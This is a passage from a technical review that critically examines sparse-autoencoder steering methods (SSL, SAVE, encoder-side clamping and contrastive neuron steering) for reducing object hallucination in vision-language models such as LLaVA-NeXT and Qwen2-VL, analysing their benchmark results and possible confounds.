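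When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average number of target words per generated text roughly doubled, from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Their measure doesn't transfer directly to SSL, because it needs words that the feature should promote, and no particular words indicate faithfulness. Researchers can still measure whether a feature affects the output at all. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses a difference in activation frequency only to narrow the dictionary to 300 candidates. It then clamps each candidate and discards those that barely change the model's next-word probabilities.

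Selecting only the top-scoring feature may also miss useful ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing only the features with the highest statistical scores steers models suboptimally across several steering methods and tasks. One likely reason is feature splitting, where a large dictionary spreads one concept over several similar features. If LLaVA-NeXT's dictionary splits the concept "this object is really there" this way, feature 47230 may cover only part of it.

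SSL also applies the directions where Hua and colleagues did not measure them. They found both features at layer 25 but steer at layer 16, and they found the faithful feature on written words but add its direction to image tokens. Only the hallucinatory direction is applied to the kind of token it came from. High test accuracy is therefore little evidence that SSL should work, and the case for it depends on how steering changes the captions.

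### What the two pushes do to a token

At layer 16, SSL changes every image token $x_v$ and every generated token $x_o$ as follows, leaving the system and prompt tokens alone:

$$x_v' = x_v + \gamma \, \frac{\|x_v\|}{\|d_{\text{faithful}}\|} \, d_{\text{faithful}}, \qquad x_o' = x_o - \gamma \, \frac{\|x_o\|}{\|d_{\text{hall}}\|} \, d_{\text{hall}}$$

(The original formula also adds a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid division by zero.) Dividing $d$ by its length gives a direction of length one, so the push is always $\gamma$ times as long as the token's own vector. Hua and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.6$ for LLaVA-NeXT.

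Take a token $x = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and a steering direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ at right angles to it. The push has length $0.6 \times 5 = 3$, so

$$x' = (3, 4) + 3 \times (0.8, -0.6) = (5.4, 2.2)$$

The new vector has length 5.83, which is 17% longer, and it points in a different direction. The angle it has turned through is

$$\theta = \arctan(0.6) \approx 31°$$

In thousands of dimensions, most pairs of directions are almost at right angles, so 31 degrees is a fair estimate of how far steering turns a typical token. This is a large change. It brings the cosine between the token and the steering direction to 0.51, while two random directions in LLaVA-NeXT's 4,096-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. Ferrando and colleagues took even larger steps in their refusal tests, about twice the length of the residual stream vector, which is a turn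 of 63 degrees for an orthogonal direction. But they changed only the end of the entity's name and the few tokens that close the question, whereas SSL changes hundreds of image tokens and the whole caption.

The subtraction is also stronger than ablating the hallucinatory direction. If a generated token has no component along $d_{\text{hall}}$, ablation would leave it unchanged, but SSL gives it a negative component equal to 60% of its length. SSL applies the same rule to every generated token, including "the", "and" and the names of correctly identified objects, rather than only to false words.

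Steering on the image side adds the same direction for a cup and an empty table, so it gives the model no information about which objects are present. It could still change how the model uses the image, for instance by changing how strongly later words attend to it. In text, Ferrando and colleagues found that the known-entity direction increased attention to the entity's name and the unknown-entity direction reduced it. Hua and colleagues measure only the output, so we don't know whether the faithful direction also increases attention to image tokens.

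### Results on LLaVA-NeXT

Hua and colleagues tested captioning by sampling 500 COCO validation images, asking for a detailed description of each, and averaging the results over five runs with different random seeds. They compared SSL with two standard ways of choosing words. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, and beam search keeps several candidate texts (here five) and returns the most probable. They also tested three methods that correct the word probabilities during decoding. DoLa contrasts the predictions of later and earlier layers, VCD contrasts the original image with a distorted copy, and CODE uses the model's own description of the image as a reference.

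| Method | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Average length | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.60 ± 0.89 | 8.03 ± 0.41 | 165.6 | 89.10 |
| Beam search | 27.20 ± 1.19 | 7.20 ± 0.39 | 174.2 | 89.30 |
| DoLa | 29.04 ± 1.08 | 7.86 ± 0.24 | 166.1 | 89.49 |
| VCD | 31.36 ± 1.99 | 8.40 ± 0.79 | 165.4 | 88.91 |
| CODE | 30.76 ± 0.92 | 8.09 ± 0.42 | 158.1 | 88.93 |
| SSL | 25.20 ± 1.49 | 6.46 ± 0.67 | 162.9 | 89.66 |

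SSL lowers CHAIR_S by 4.4 points compared with greedy decoding, from 148 to 126 captions with a false object out of 500. CHAIR_I falls by about a fifth. The difference is large relative to the variation between runs, and the captions are only 2% shorter, so shortening does not explain the result. However, a caption can omit a real object and describe the lighting instead without getting shorter, and the comparison does not include recall, which would measure such omissions.

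Beam search alone achieves more than half of SSL's improvement in CHAIR_S over greedy decoding, with longer captions and no change to the activations. SSL beats beam search by 2.0 points, which is not much larger than the standard deviations of 1.19 and 1.49, so with five runs we should be less sure of this lead than of its lead over greedy decoding. SSL adds very little computing time, whereas beam search extends five texts at once.

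On POPE, F1 rises by an average of 0.56 points across the random, popular and adversarial questions. Hua and colleagues report no spread for these scores, and DoLa comes within 0.17 points of SSL, so the improvement may not be meaningful. When the model's first word is "yes" or "no", any change in that answer must come from adding the faithful direction to the image tokens, because there are no generated tokens yet from which SSL could subtract the hallucinatory direction. The small gain therefore suggests that adding the faithful direction does little for direct questions about objects. For captions, SSL uses both directions, and the published results do not separate their effects.

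Hua and colleagues also reversed both signs, subtracting the faithful direction from the image tokens and adding the hallucinatory direction to the generated ones. This raised both CHAIR scores on LLaVA-NeXT and the two other models they tested. If SSL worked only because any large disturbance makes captions more cautious, the reversed version should have lowered the scores too. This dependence on sign is the study's best evidence that the directions are related to false objects.

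The reversal is weaker evidence about what the directions represent. Steering this strongly could increase hallucination by damaging the model's use of the image, and many unrelated directions might do the same. A direction for plain, factual style could also produce the whole pattern, since steering toward that style would reduce risky claims and steering away from it would increase them. Steering with random features at the same strength would help distinguish these explanations. Ferrando and colleagues did this with ten random features, but Hua and colleagues used random features only in the classification test. They also did not compare SSL with a dense steering vector computed from the same 1,784 examples.

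### Does it help to scale the push to each token?

Hua and colleagues present scaling to each token's length as a separate contribution and test it by removing it. Without the scaling, they add or subtract $\alpha d$ with the same $\alpha$ for every token, and set $\alpha$ to the value of $\gamma$. On LLaVA-NeXT, CHAIR_S is 25.20 with scaling and 28.40 without, and CHAIR_I is 6.46 with scaling and 7.79 without. They conclude that adapting the strength to each token is important.

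But the fixed version also changes the average strength. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and a decoder direction of length one, which is a common convention, the push has length 0.6 regardless of the token. For an orthogonal push, the two versions compare as follows:

| Length of the token's vector | Turn with $\alpha = 0.6$ | Turn with $\gamma = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31° | 31° |
| 10 | 3.4° | 31° |
| 100 | 0.3° | 31° |

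The versions are equally strong only if the token's vector is as long as the decoder direction. Measurements on related models suggest that residual vectors are much longer. *LatentLens* (2026) examined nine combinations of language models and image encoders, some using Llama 3 8B, the language model in LLaVA-NeXT-8B. Image token vectors were often 10 to 100 times as long as text token vectors, and with Llama 3 some had lengths above 100,000. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) also finds that image token vectors are consistently longer than text token vectors.

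Researchers also use steps much larger than 0.6 on text tokens in Llama models. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) steers with SAE directions at lengths of 8 to 14, and Ferrando and colleagues used a coefficient of 20 on Llama 3.1 8B when they measured attention. A fixed push of 0.6 probably has little effect on the text tokens in LLaVA-NeXT and almost none on its image tokens.

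The scores fit this explanation. On LLaVA-NeXT, the fixed version reduces CHAIR_S by only about a quarter as much as SSL does, and on InstructBLIP it scores 45.40, compared with 45.44 without steering. In a separate test of steering strengths, Hua and colleagues ran the scaled version on LLaVA-NeXT with $\gamma = 0.2$ and got a CHAIR_S of 28.36, almost the same as the fixed version's 28.40. Much or all of the advantage they attribute to adaptivity could therefore come from stronger steering.

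A fair comparison would set the fixed strength to 0.6 times the average length of the vectors at layer 16, with one value for image tokens and another for generated tokens. Both versions would then push equally hard on average, and any remaining difference would come from adapting to individual tokens. That difference would probably be small for generated tokens. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) finds that vector lengths in Llama models vary relatively little at middle and later layers, at least at the last token of a prompt, and *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports tightly concentrated lengths across seven text models. The fixed push turns a vector of average length by 31 degrees, one that is 10% longer by 29 degrees, and one that is 10% shorter by 34 degrees. Vector lengths may vary more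 among image tokens, so adapting to each one could matter more.

Scaling is still a sensible way to express the strength because it makes layers and models easier to compare. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that vectors in Gemma 2 2B grow longer with depth. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) recommends expressing strength as a fraction of the residual length, because the effect of a raw coefficient depends on the model and the steering vector's length.

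## Does strengthening one visual feature make the model rely more on the image?

Park and colleagues designed SAVE to make a vision-language model use more of what the image shows. They published it in December 2025 and presented it at WACV 2026, a computer vision conference. SAVE strengthens a single SAE feature, which they call a visual understanding feature because it is more active when the model answers questions about objects correctly. On the three models they tested, this reduced the share of captions with a false object by 18% to 50%. There is much less evidence for their explanation that the model relies more on the image.

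### Finding the feature with yes/no questions

Park and colleagues compared the model's answers to questions, rather than words in captions as Hua and colleagues did. They asked the model 10,000 questions about whether a picture contains a given object, half about present objects and half about absent ones. They chose the absent objects using a procedure from LURE, an earlier method for reducing hallucination. GPT-3.5 reads a description of a scene and lists three other objects that are likely to appear in it. For example, it might list a refrigerator for a kitchen with an oven and a sink. The language prior therefore favours a wrong "yes" on many of the questions about absent objects, as it does in POPE's adversarial setting.

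They then split the SAE activations by whether the answer was correct and gave each feature the same kind of score $s_j$ as Hua and colleagues did, here its activation frequency on correct answers minus its frequency on wrong ones. They used the feature with the highest score as the visual understanding feature and the one with the most negative score as the hallucination feature. Park and colleagues measured how well each feature separates the two groups by its AUROC, the probability that the feature is more active on a random example from its own group than on a random example from the other. The visual understanding feature reached 0.93 and the hallucination feature 0.82, where 0.5 is chance.

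The three models are LLaVA-1.6, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL-7B. LLaVA-1.6 and LLaVA-NeXT are two names for the same family, but Park and colleagues use the first for a version built on the language model Mistral 7B and the second for the version built on Llama 3 8B. SAVE uses addition on LLaVA-1.6 and replacement on the other two.

Park and colleagues edit only the query tokens (the words of the user's question or instruction). A token can attend only to earlier tokens, and LLaVA's prompts normally place the image before the question, so the edit does not change the image tokens' vectors. At best, SAVE can therefore change how the model uses the visual information already in those vectors, but it cannot add more.

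### Visual evidence, confidence or a preference for "no"?

The name "visual understanding feature" is an interpretation. The probe shows only that the feature is more active when the model answers correctly, and correct answers may differ from wrong ones in several ways.

One of them is the answer itself. Suppose the model wrongly says "yes" about 1,000 of the 5,000 absent objects and wrongly says "no" about 250 of the 5,000 present ones. Its answers then divide as follows:

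| | "Yes" | "No" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 4,750 | 4,000 | 8,750 |
| Wrong answers | 1,000 | 250 | 1,250 |

A feature that is active whenever the model is about to answer "no" would be active on 46% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, which gives it a score of 0.26. It might rank high in the dictionary even though it contains no information about the picture beyond the answer. Balancing the questions does not prevent this, because the errors are still unbalanced.

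But a pure answer feature could not reach an AUROC of 0.93 on these questions. The AUROC of a feature that is either on or off is $(1 + s_j)/2$, or 0.63 in the example. Even if the model made very few errors and all of them were false "yes" answers, about half of the correct answers would still be "yes", so $s_j$ could not exceed 0.5 and the AUROC could not exceed 0.75. The selected feature must carry other information, though it could still be partly related to the answer.

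Confidence is harder to rule out as an explanation. Models tend to be more confident when they are right, so a feature that tracks confidence would also separate correct answers from wrong ones, whether the confidence came from the image or from the language prior. Strengthening the known-entity feature in Gemma 2, for example, made the model more likely to answer but gave it no new facts.

Comparing right and wrong answers cannot show whether a feature tracks confidence or visual evidence, but two other kinds of questions could. When the model assigns high probability to there being a refrigerator in a kitchen that has none, a confidence feature should be active and a visual evidence feature should not. The same should be true when the model can answer a question correctly without the picture.

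Park and colleagues used four tasks from MME, a yes/no benchmark, to test whether the feature helps with more than the presence of objects. They also repeated the search with AMBER questions about existence, colour, count and relations, to see whether a broader probe finds more useful features.

| MME task | Unsteered | Feature from object questions | Features from AMBER questions |
|---|---|---|---|
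| Existence | 195 | 200 | 200 |
| Colour | 155 | 160 | 160 |
| Count | 115 | 115 | 120 |
| Position | 93.3 | 93.3 | 98.3 |

They conclude that cues about the existence of objects also help with colour, and that the AMBER features bring broader improvements. However, each of these MME tasks has only 60 questions, two for each of 30 images. The score is the percentage of correct answers plus the percentage of images with both answers correct. One more correct answer adds $1.67 + 3.33 = 5$ points if the image's other answer is already correct, so each improvement in the table could come from a single question and is too small to show what the feature represents.

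### How much the captions improve

For the caption test, Park and colleagues used 500 COCO images and compared each steered model with the same model without steering:

| Model | CHAIR_S unsteered | CHAIR_S with SAVE | Captions with a false object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 156 → 107 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 34.2 | 28.0 | 171 → 140 |
| Qwen2-VL | 40.0 | 20.2 | 200 → 101 |

On LLaVA-1.6, CHAIR_I also fell, from 7.9 to 5.4. Park and colleagues tested both drops with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the steered and unsteered captions image by image. The p-values were 0.00002 for CHAIR_S and 0.019 for CHAIR_I, so chance variation between images is unlikely to explain the drops.

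Park and colleagues chose the steering strength by comparing scores on the benchmark itself, and the test does not account for that choice. Strength had a large effect at layer 24 of LLaVA-1.6, where CHAIR_S was 32.2 at a strength of 5, 29.4 at 10 and 21.4 at 15. A strength of 5 was slightly worse than no steering, and nearly all of the gain appeared between 10 and 15.

On LLaVA-NeXT, the best result looks more fragile. The comparison of strengths in Park and colleagues' supplement gives:

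| Clamped value | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR_S | 31.8 | 32.2 | 32.0 | 29.2 | 31.4 |

The score for a value of 15 is 28.0 in the main results but 29.2 in the supplement, for what appears to be the same setting. More importantly, the scores on either side of 15 are 32.0 and 31.4. The mean over the five settings is 31.3, an improvement of 2.9 points over the unsteered model, compared with 6.2 points at 15. Part of the improvement at 15 may therefore be luck.

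The scores are nearly constant between clamped values of 3 and 10, so a reconstruction control is also needed. If a feature has a real effect, clamping it three times higher should usually change the output more. The drop is about two points and hardly depends on the clamped value, so some of the improvement might come from losing the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. TopK might even remove the low values. Running LLaVA-NeXT on the unedited reconstruction would show how much of the drop remains. LLaVA-1.6 does not need this control, because SAVE uses addition there.

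Caption length could explain some of the gain too. In a comparison of running costs on LLaVA-NeXT, the unsteered model generated 215 tokens and the steered model 174, or 19% fewer. If false objects arise at a constant rate per token, a cut of this size would lower CHAIR_S from 34.2% to

$$1 - (1 - 0.342)^{174/215} \approx 28.7\%$$

without making any individual claim more reliable. This is close to the reported 28.0%. It is only a rough estimate, because the token counts may not come from the same captions as the CHAIR scores. Shortening also wouldn't lower CHAIR_I unless the later parts of captions contain a higher proportion of false objects, so it is a less likely explanation for LLaVA-1.6, where CHAIR_I fell by almost a third. Reporting recall would help on all three models.

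### Small changes on direct questions

SAVE changes POPE scores far less than caption scores. On LLaVA-1.6, average F1 rose from about 89.4 to 89.65 and accuracy rose from about 89.3% to 89.6%, which is eight or nine more correct answers out of 3,000. On LLaVA-NeXT, accuracy rose by only 0.10 to 0.13 points, or three to four answers. Qwen2-VL's accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions fell from 86.70% to 85.17%, about 46 more errors.

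This is surprising because the feature came from object-presence questions, and POPE is almost the same task as the probe. A feature that improves the use of visual evidence should help there first. One possible reason is that POPE leaves less room for improvement, since the unsteered models already answer about nine in ten questions correctly. Another is that steering mainly changes which objects the model mentions, while POPE's questions already name the object.

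MMHal-Bench shows a larger gain on LLaVA-1.6. GPT-4's average rating rose from 2.83 to 3.21, and the share of answers it judged to contain a hallucination fell from 45% to 29%. Strengthening the hallucination feature instead lowered the rating to 2.23 and raised the hallucination rate to 55%. But the benchmark has only 96 questions, so SAVE's reduction in hallucinations amounts to about 15 answers. The ratings also vary a lot between similar settings. On LLaVA-NeXT, raising the clamped value from 10 to 15 lowered the average from 3.22 to 2.85, a drop almost as large as the whole improvement on LLaVA-1.6.

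The gains on LLaVA-1.6 also come from different steering settings. Park and colleagues used layer 24 with a strength of 15 for CHAIR, layer 24 with a strength of 10 for POPE, and layer 20 with a strength of 5 for MMHal-Bench. At the MMHal-Bench setting, CHAIR_S was 31.6, slightly worse than without steering. At the POPE setting, it was 29.4, less than two points better than without steering. The CHAIR setting kept POPE's F1 at 89.55, so the large improvement in captions did not make answers to direct questions worse. Still, a user who has to choose one setting for all requests should not expect all three published improvements.

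### One feature or several?

SSL strengthens a faithful direction and suppresses a hallucinatory one. Park and colleagues tested the same idea on LLaVA-1.6, along with versions that strengthen several visual understanding features at once. All the steered versions use layer 24 and $\alpha = 15$:

| Steering | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 7.9 |
| Strengthen the top visual feature | 21.4 | 5.4 |
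| Suppress the hallucination feature | 29.8 | 6.5 |
| Both of these | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Strengthen the top three visual features | 30.2 | 7.2 |
| Strengthen the top five visual features | 30.6 | 7.5 |

All five steered versions score better than the unsteered model, but the one that strengthens a single visual feature scores far better than the rest. Suppressing the hallucination feature reduces faulty captions only from 156 to 149. Park and colleagues infer that the visual feature provides the main correction and that steering additional features adds noise.

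The comparison may partly reflect the total size of the push, however. If each direction has length one, the directions are nearly at right angles and every one receives the full strength of 15, then their sum has length

$$15\sqrt{n}$$

for $n$ features. That is 21 for two features, 26 for three and 34 for five. Since 15 was the best strength tested for one feature, the larger combinations may simply steer too hard. Dividing a total of 15 between the features would create the opposite problem, because three features would receive 5 each, and the top feature had no benefit at that strength. A fairer test would find the best strength for each combination separately, using images outside the benchmark. The same applies to the hallucination feature, which might work better at another strength.

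The ablation therefore doesn't show that SSL's second direction is useless. SSL subtracts its hallucinatory direction from the tokens the model has written, whereas SAVE never edits those tokens. If that direction helps by changing how the model continues its own caption, editing the query would be a poor way to test it. Without results for each SSL direction alone, we can't tell from the two studies whether two directions are better than one when each acts on the tokens that suit it. Park and colleagues' public code can strengthen the visual feature, suppress the hallucination feature or do both, so part of this comparison would be easy to repeat.

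Comparing the final scores doesn't resolve this either, because the two studies must have tested the model under different conditions. Both methods use the same dictionary on LLaVA-NeXT, but the unsteered CHAIR_S scores differ by 4.6 points, which is more than SSL's improvement.

### Does SAVE make the model prefer one answer?

A steering method can change POPE scores by making a model say "yes" or "no" more often. To check for this, Park and colleagues counted the questions that LLaVA-NeXT answered wrongly before steering and correctly afterwards. Averaged over the three POPE settings, 37 of these answers changed from "yes" to "no" and 41 from "no" to "yes". Because the two counts are close, they conclude that steering doesn't bias the model toward either answer.

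This count includes only the corrections. Together they come to 78 of the 3,000 questions in each setting, yet accuracy rose by only three or four questions. If both results come from the same steering setting, about 75 answers that were correct before must have become wrong. Their direction matters just as much. If 60 of them changed from "no" to "yes" and 15 from "yes" to "no", the steered model would say "yes" 49 times more often overall:

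$$(41 + 60) - (37 + 15) = 49$$

With the numbers reversed, it would say "yes" 41 times less often. Balanced corrections are compatible with either.

For the other models, we can recover the answers from the published accuracy and F1. Let $A$ be the accuracy, $r$ the share of present objects that get a "yes", and $q$ the share of absent objects that get a "yes". Because POPE asks equally many questions about present and absent objects,

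$$r = \frac{F_1 (1 - A)}{1 - F_1}, \qquad q = r + 1 - 2A$$

This gives approximately the following shares:

| Model and questions | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, all settings, unsteered | 90% | 12% |
| LLaVA-1.6, all settings, SAVE | 90% | 11% |
| Qwen2-VL, adversarial, unsteered | 84% | 11% |
| Qwen2-VL, adversarial, SAVE | 90% | 20% |

The claim of no answer bias is well supported on LLaVA-1.6, where the steered model recognises present objects as often as before and wrongly affirms slightly fewer absent ones. The claim fails on Qwen2-VL, where the steered model affirms roughly 90 more present objects but also roughly 135 more absent ones. These false affirmations are object hallucinations, and they increase on the model whose captions improved the most.

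The direction of the bias also varies. Park and colleagues report POPE scores for Qwen2-VL with steering at layer 24, which imply that the model says "yes" to only about 77% of present objects and about 4% of absent ones, averaged over the three settings. This is a clear shift towards "no". Each layer has its own SAE and selected feature. At least in Qwen2-VL, features from this probe seem to influence which answer the model prefers, as well as or instead of how accurately it reads the image.

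### How a false "boat" disappears

To study how steering changes captions, Park and colleagues measured the probability of one false word at each layer of LLaVA-NeXT, with and without steering. The unsteered model had written "In the distance, a boat" about a picture with no boat. They gave the steered and unsteered models the same text up to "a", so any difference in the probability of "boat" must come from steering and not from earlier words in the caption.

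In the unsteered model, the probability of "boat" rose sharply at the second-to-last layer. With SAVE, this rise did not occur, and the model favoured "mountain". Park and colleagues take this to mean that steering suppresses a late shift towards hallucination and brings the prediction closer to the image.

The example shows that editing the query can prevent a particular false word, but it does not show whether the model used the image to reject that word. Steering could instead have lowered the probability of many words for specific objects, or made the model prefer words for scenery. Repeating the measurement for objects that the image does contain would help test this. If the feature increases the use of visual evidence, steering should lower the probability of words for absent objects without lowering it for objects that are present.

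Replacing "boat" with "mountain" also removes a CHAIR error whether or not there is a mountain in the picture, because CHAIR's 80 categories include boats but not mountains. In a similar example from Park and colleagues, the unsteered caption describes a person sitting in a chair with one arm on the armrest, while the steered passage describes a blurred background, some illegible text on a wall and soft light from the left. These details may all be correct, but CHAIR checks none of them. We can't tell from selected examples how common such changes of subject are, but they are another reason to measure recall.

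### More attention to the image

Park and colleagues' most direct evidence about reliance on the image comes from attention measurements on POPE questions. They averaged the generated token's attention to query tokens and to image tokens over layers 25 to 32 of LLaVA-NeXT. Steering decreased attention to the query and increased attention to the image. They conclude that SAVE makes the model depend less on text and more on visual evidence.

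But SAVE edits the query tokens, which are the same tokens that lose attention. An attention head gives each token a score $u_i$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_k e^{u_k}}$$

Suppose the terms $e^{u_i}$ add up to 4 for the query tokens, 2 for the image tokens and 4 for everything else. The image then receives 20% of the attention. If the edit makes the query tokens match less well, so that their total falls from 4 to 2, the weights become:

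| | Query | Image | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| After the edit | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The image's share of attention has increased by a quarter although its attention scores haven't changed. Almost any edit that makes later tokens attend less to the query tokens would have this effect, including one that damages the query tokens. We could detect this by comparing the attention on the image with the attention on the other tokens, such as the system prompt. In the example, the image receives half as much attention as those tokens both before and after the edit. If steering specifically directed attention to the image, that ratio would rise.

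Park and colleagues measured attention on POPE, where LLaVA-NeXT gained three or four correct answers in 3,000 with SAVE, so the shift in attention made almost no difference to accuracy on these questions. SAVE improved captions more, but they did not report attention measurements for captions.

Even a real increase in attention to the image may not improve the model's answers. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared attention on correct and wrong answers, using questions for which human annotators had marked the part of the image that holds the evidence. In several model families, the deeper layers gave much more attention to the marked region than to the rest of the image, even when the final answer was wrong. In one error, the model attended to the right region and read "Logitech" on a product, but the language prior still determined its answer. It associated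 "Logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in training text.

It also matters which parts of the image the model attends to. Liu and colleagues used deep-layer attention to darken the less relevant parts of the picture, then asked the model the question again. This raised the exact-match accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 73.4% to 78.4%, averaged over four tasks. Instructing the model to attend to the visual evidence raised it only to 73.9%. The tasks mostly involve reading text in documents and photographs, so the results are limited evidence about object hallucination. However, they show that a model may already attend to useful evidence and still answer better when that evidence stands out more. Park and colleagues report only the total attention to the image, which could increase while most of it goes to irrelevant patches. When an object is absent, there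 is no single right patch to attend to, because the model has to establish that the object appears nowhere in the image.

*SAVAA* (2026), however, provides evidence that makes Park and colleagues' explanation plausible. It amplifies attention to the image directly, adjusting the strength at each step of writing. This lowered CHAIR_S by at least 3.6 points on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, 7.6 on Qwen3-VL-8B and 7.0 on InternVL3.5-8B, while F1 scores stayed level or rose slightly. On AMBER, it reduced hallucination with only a marginal loss of coverage, so the captions did not improve simply by leaving out objects. Changing attention can therefore reduce false objects in captions. As with SAVE, the gains were clear in captions, and there was little room for improvement on yes/no questions. But *SAVAA* changed attention deliberately, whereas in SAVE the attention shift is one of several consequences of the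 edit, and any of the others could be responsible for the gain.

An SAE can also strengthen visual information in a way that depends on the picture. Chatzoudis and Li (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, work on CLIP's image encoder without a language model that writes answers. Their method, VS2, amplifies all the features that are active for an image and adds the resulting change to the activation. If every active feature grows by a fraction $\beta$, the result in the notation used above is

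$$x' = x + \beta \sum_j z_j d_j = x + \beta(\hat{x} - b)$$

This moves each image further from the SAE's learned centre $b$, in a direction that depends on the image's content. It shifts a picture of a cup differently from one of an empty table, whereas SAVE makes the same addition to both in LLaVA-1.6. VS2 improved classification accuracy by up to 4.12% across nine datasets. In a controlled test of the upper limit, amplifying only selected features raised the gain to as much as 21.44%. Chatzoudis and Li infer that the features that matter most for reconstructing an activation need not be the ones that help with the task. This supports Park and colleagues' decision to select a feature by its relation to correct answers, although classifying an image is a different problem from describing it without mentioning objects that aren't there.

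Researchers could test reliance directly by changing the image instead of examining attention weights. They could give the steered and unsteered models the same question or partial caption, once with the real photograph and once with the relevant object removed, and compare how much the probability of that object's name changes. If SAVE makes the model rely more on the image, removing the object should change the probability more with steering than without it. If the feature mainly makes the model more cautious, steering should lower the probability by a similar amount for both pictures.

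## Can the error be corrected in the image encoder?

SSL and SAVE steer the language model, after the image has been encoded. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik et al., 2025) puts the SAE in the image encoder instead. Clamping one feature there made LLaVA-1.5 write about pencils when the image was blank. This gives control over what the model describes, but the paper does not test whether it reduces hallucination. *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering* (Lyu, Cheng et al., 2026) tests this with a method that compares each image with a noisy copy. On LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with a false object fell from 55.1% to 51.2%. About two-thirds of that drop does not depend on any individual feature.

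*Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes how LLaVA's encoder and projector run independently of the language model and produce image tokens that stay fixed while the model writes. A single edit in the encoder therefore affects every word of a caption and the answer to every question about the picture. The edit can strengthen a faint detail before the language model receives it, but it can't restore a detail the encoder never recorded.

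### Adding and removing objects

Pach and colleagues trained their SAE on vectors from layer 22 of LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder, computed from ImageNet photographs. The SAE has about 65,000 features, 64 times the number of dimensions in those vectors, and about 20 features are active for each token. They used a Matryoshka SAE, which is trained so that a small first group of features gives a rough reconstruction by itself and larger groups refine it.

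To measure how consistently a feature responds to one kind of content, they compare the images that activate it. A separate encoder rates the similarity $s_{nm}$ of every pair of images, and the monosemanticity score averages these ratings, giving more weight to pairs on which the feature is strongly active:

$$\text{MS}_j = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

$a_n$ is the feature's activation on image $n$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. (The paper prints the number of pairs as the denominator, but a feature that is inactive on most images would then score near zero, and the reported scores reach 1.00.) Suppose a feature has activation 1 on two koala pictures and 0.2 on a truck picture. If the koala pictures have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the truck picture, the score is 0.94/1.4, or 0.67. If the feature were equally active on all three, the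 score would be 0.37.

The best single coordinates of CLIP's own vectors score 0.01, while the best features in the widest dictionaries score 1.00. The average feature in a dictionary of this type and width at layer 22 scores only 0.18. In 1,000 comparisons, 71 people judged which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, and the majority agreed with the score 79% of the time.

To steer the model, the researchers clamped one feature on every image token and passed the SAE's reconstruction to the projector. They gave LLaVA-1.5 a white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the "pencil" feature, the poem first took on attributes of pencils and then became entirely about pencils. They also clamped features to negative values, which an SAE never produces by itself. When they did this with a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board, the model first mistook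 the knives for wooden utensils and then left them out, but still described the board and the strawberries.

In a larger test, the model described the white image in one word while 1,000 features were clamped to 100, one at a time. Steering raised the average similarity between the word and the images that most activate the clamped feature from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of images and class names average 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283, so the increase was about half the gap between random and correct pairs.

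Both kinds of edit make the answer less faithful to the picture. Describing a pencil in a blank image is an object hallucination, and leaving out real knives is an omission. Later work also studies steering through encoder features. *SAE++* (2026) clamps groups of features in the encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B to insert or suppress concepts, and *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how steerable such features are in LLaVA. To reduce hallucination, a method must also identify which active features are wrong for a particular image.

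### Does the error begin in the encoder?

Editing the encoder makes most sense if the encoder contributes to the error. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *SHIELD* that it does. When they gave LLaVA-1.5 images of pure random noise with POPE questions, the model often answered that common objects such as cars, chairs and tables were present. They infer that, whatever the input, the encoder represents objects that dominated its training data.

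*Identify, Isolate, and Purge* (2025) also adds noise to images but attributes hallucinations mainly to the language model. It uses the noise to weaken the visual information so that the language prior determines the answer. Either explanation could account for a model falsely reporting a chair in response to noise, since chairs are common in both photographs and text.

Lyu and colleagues offer more specific evidence that errors can start in the encoder. They trained an SAE in almost the same way as Pach and colleagues and examined its features (which they call neurons) when LLaVA-1.5 made mistakes. In one photograph, a table holds cake, fruit and crackers but no fork. The model mentioned a fork, and a fork feature was active in the encoder. The language model can't have caused that activation because it hadn't run yet. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model correctly answered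 that there was no fork. In another picture, a partly hidden sheep activated a dog feature, and the model wrongly said there was a dog until the researchers set that feature to −10.

However, a negative value not only removes the false signal but also pushes the image away from "dog", which might change the answer even if the original error came from the language prior. Setting the feature to zero would better test whether its activation caused the mistake. A negative value might also hide a real dog. In another demonstration, Lyu and colleagues removed a dog that was in the picture by setting either one feature to −100 or three features to −10 each.

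### Comparing an image with its noisy copy

Contrastive Neuron Steering (CNS) selects its edits without information about which object is false. Lyu and colleagues first recorded the 20 most active features for each of many COCO images, and ten of the about 65,000 features made the list for every image. The pictures that activate these "always-on" features most strongly share general textures or colours but no particular object. The researchers call the remaining top features image-specific.

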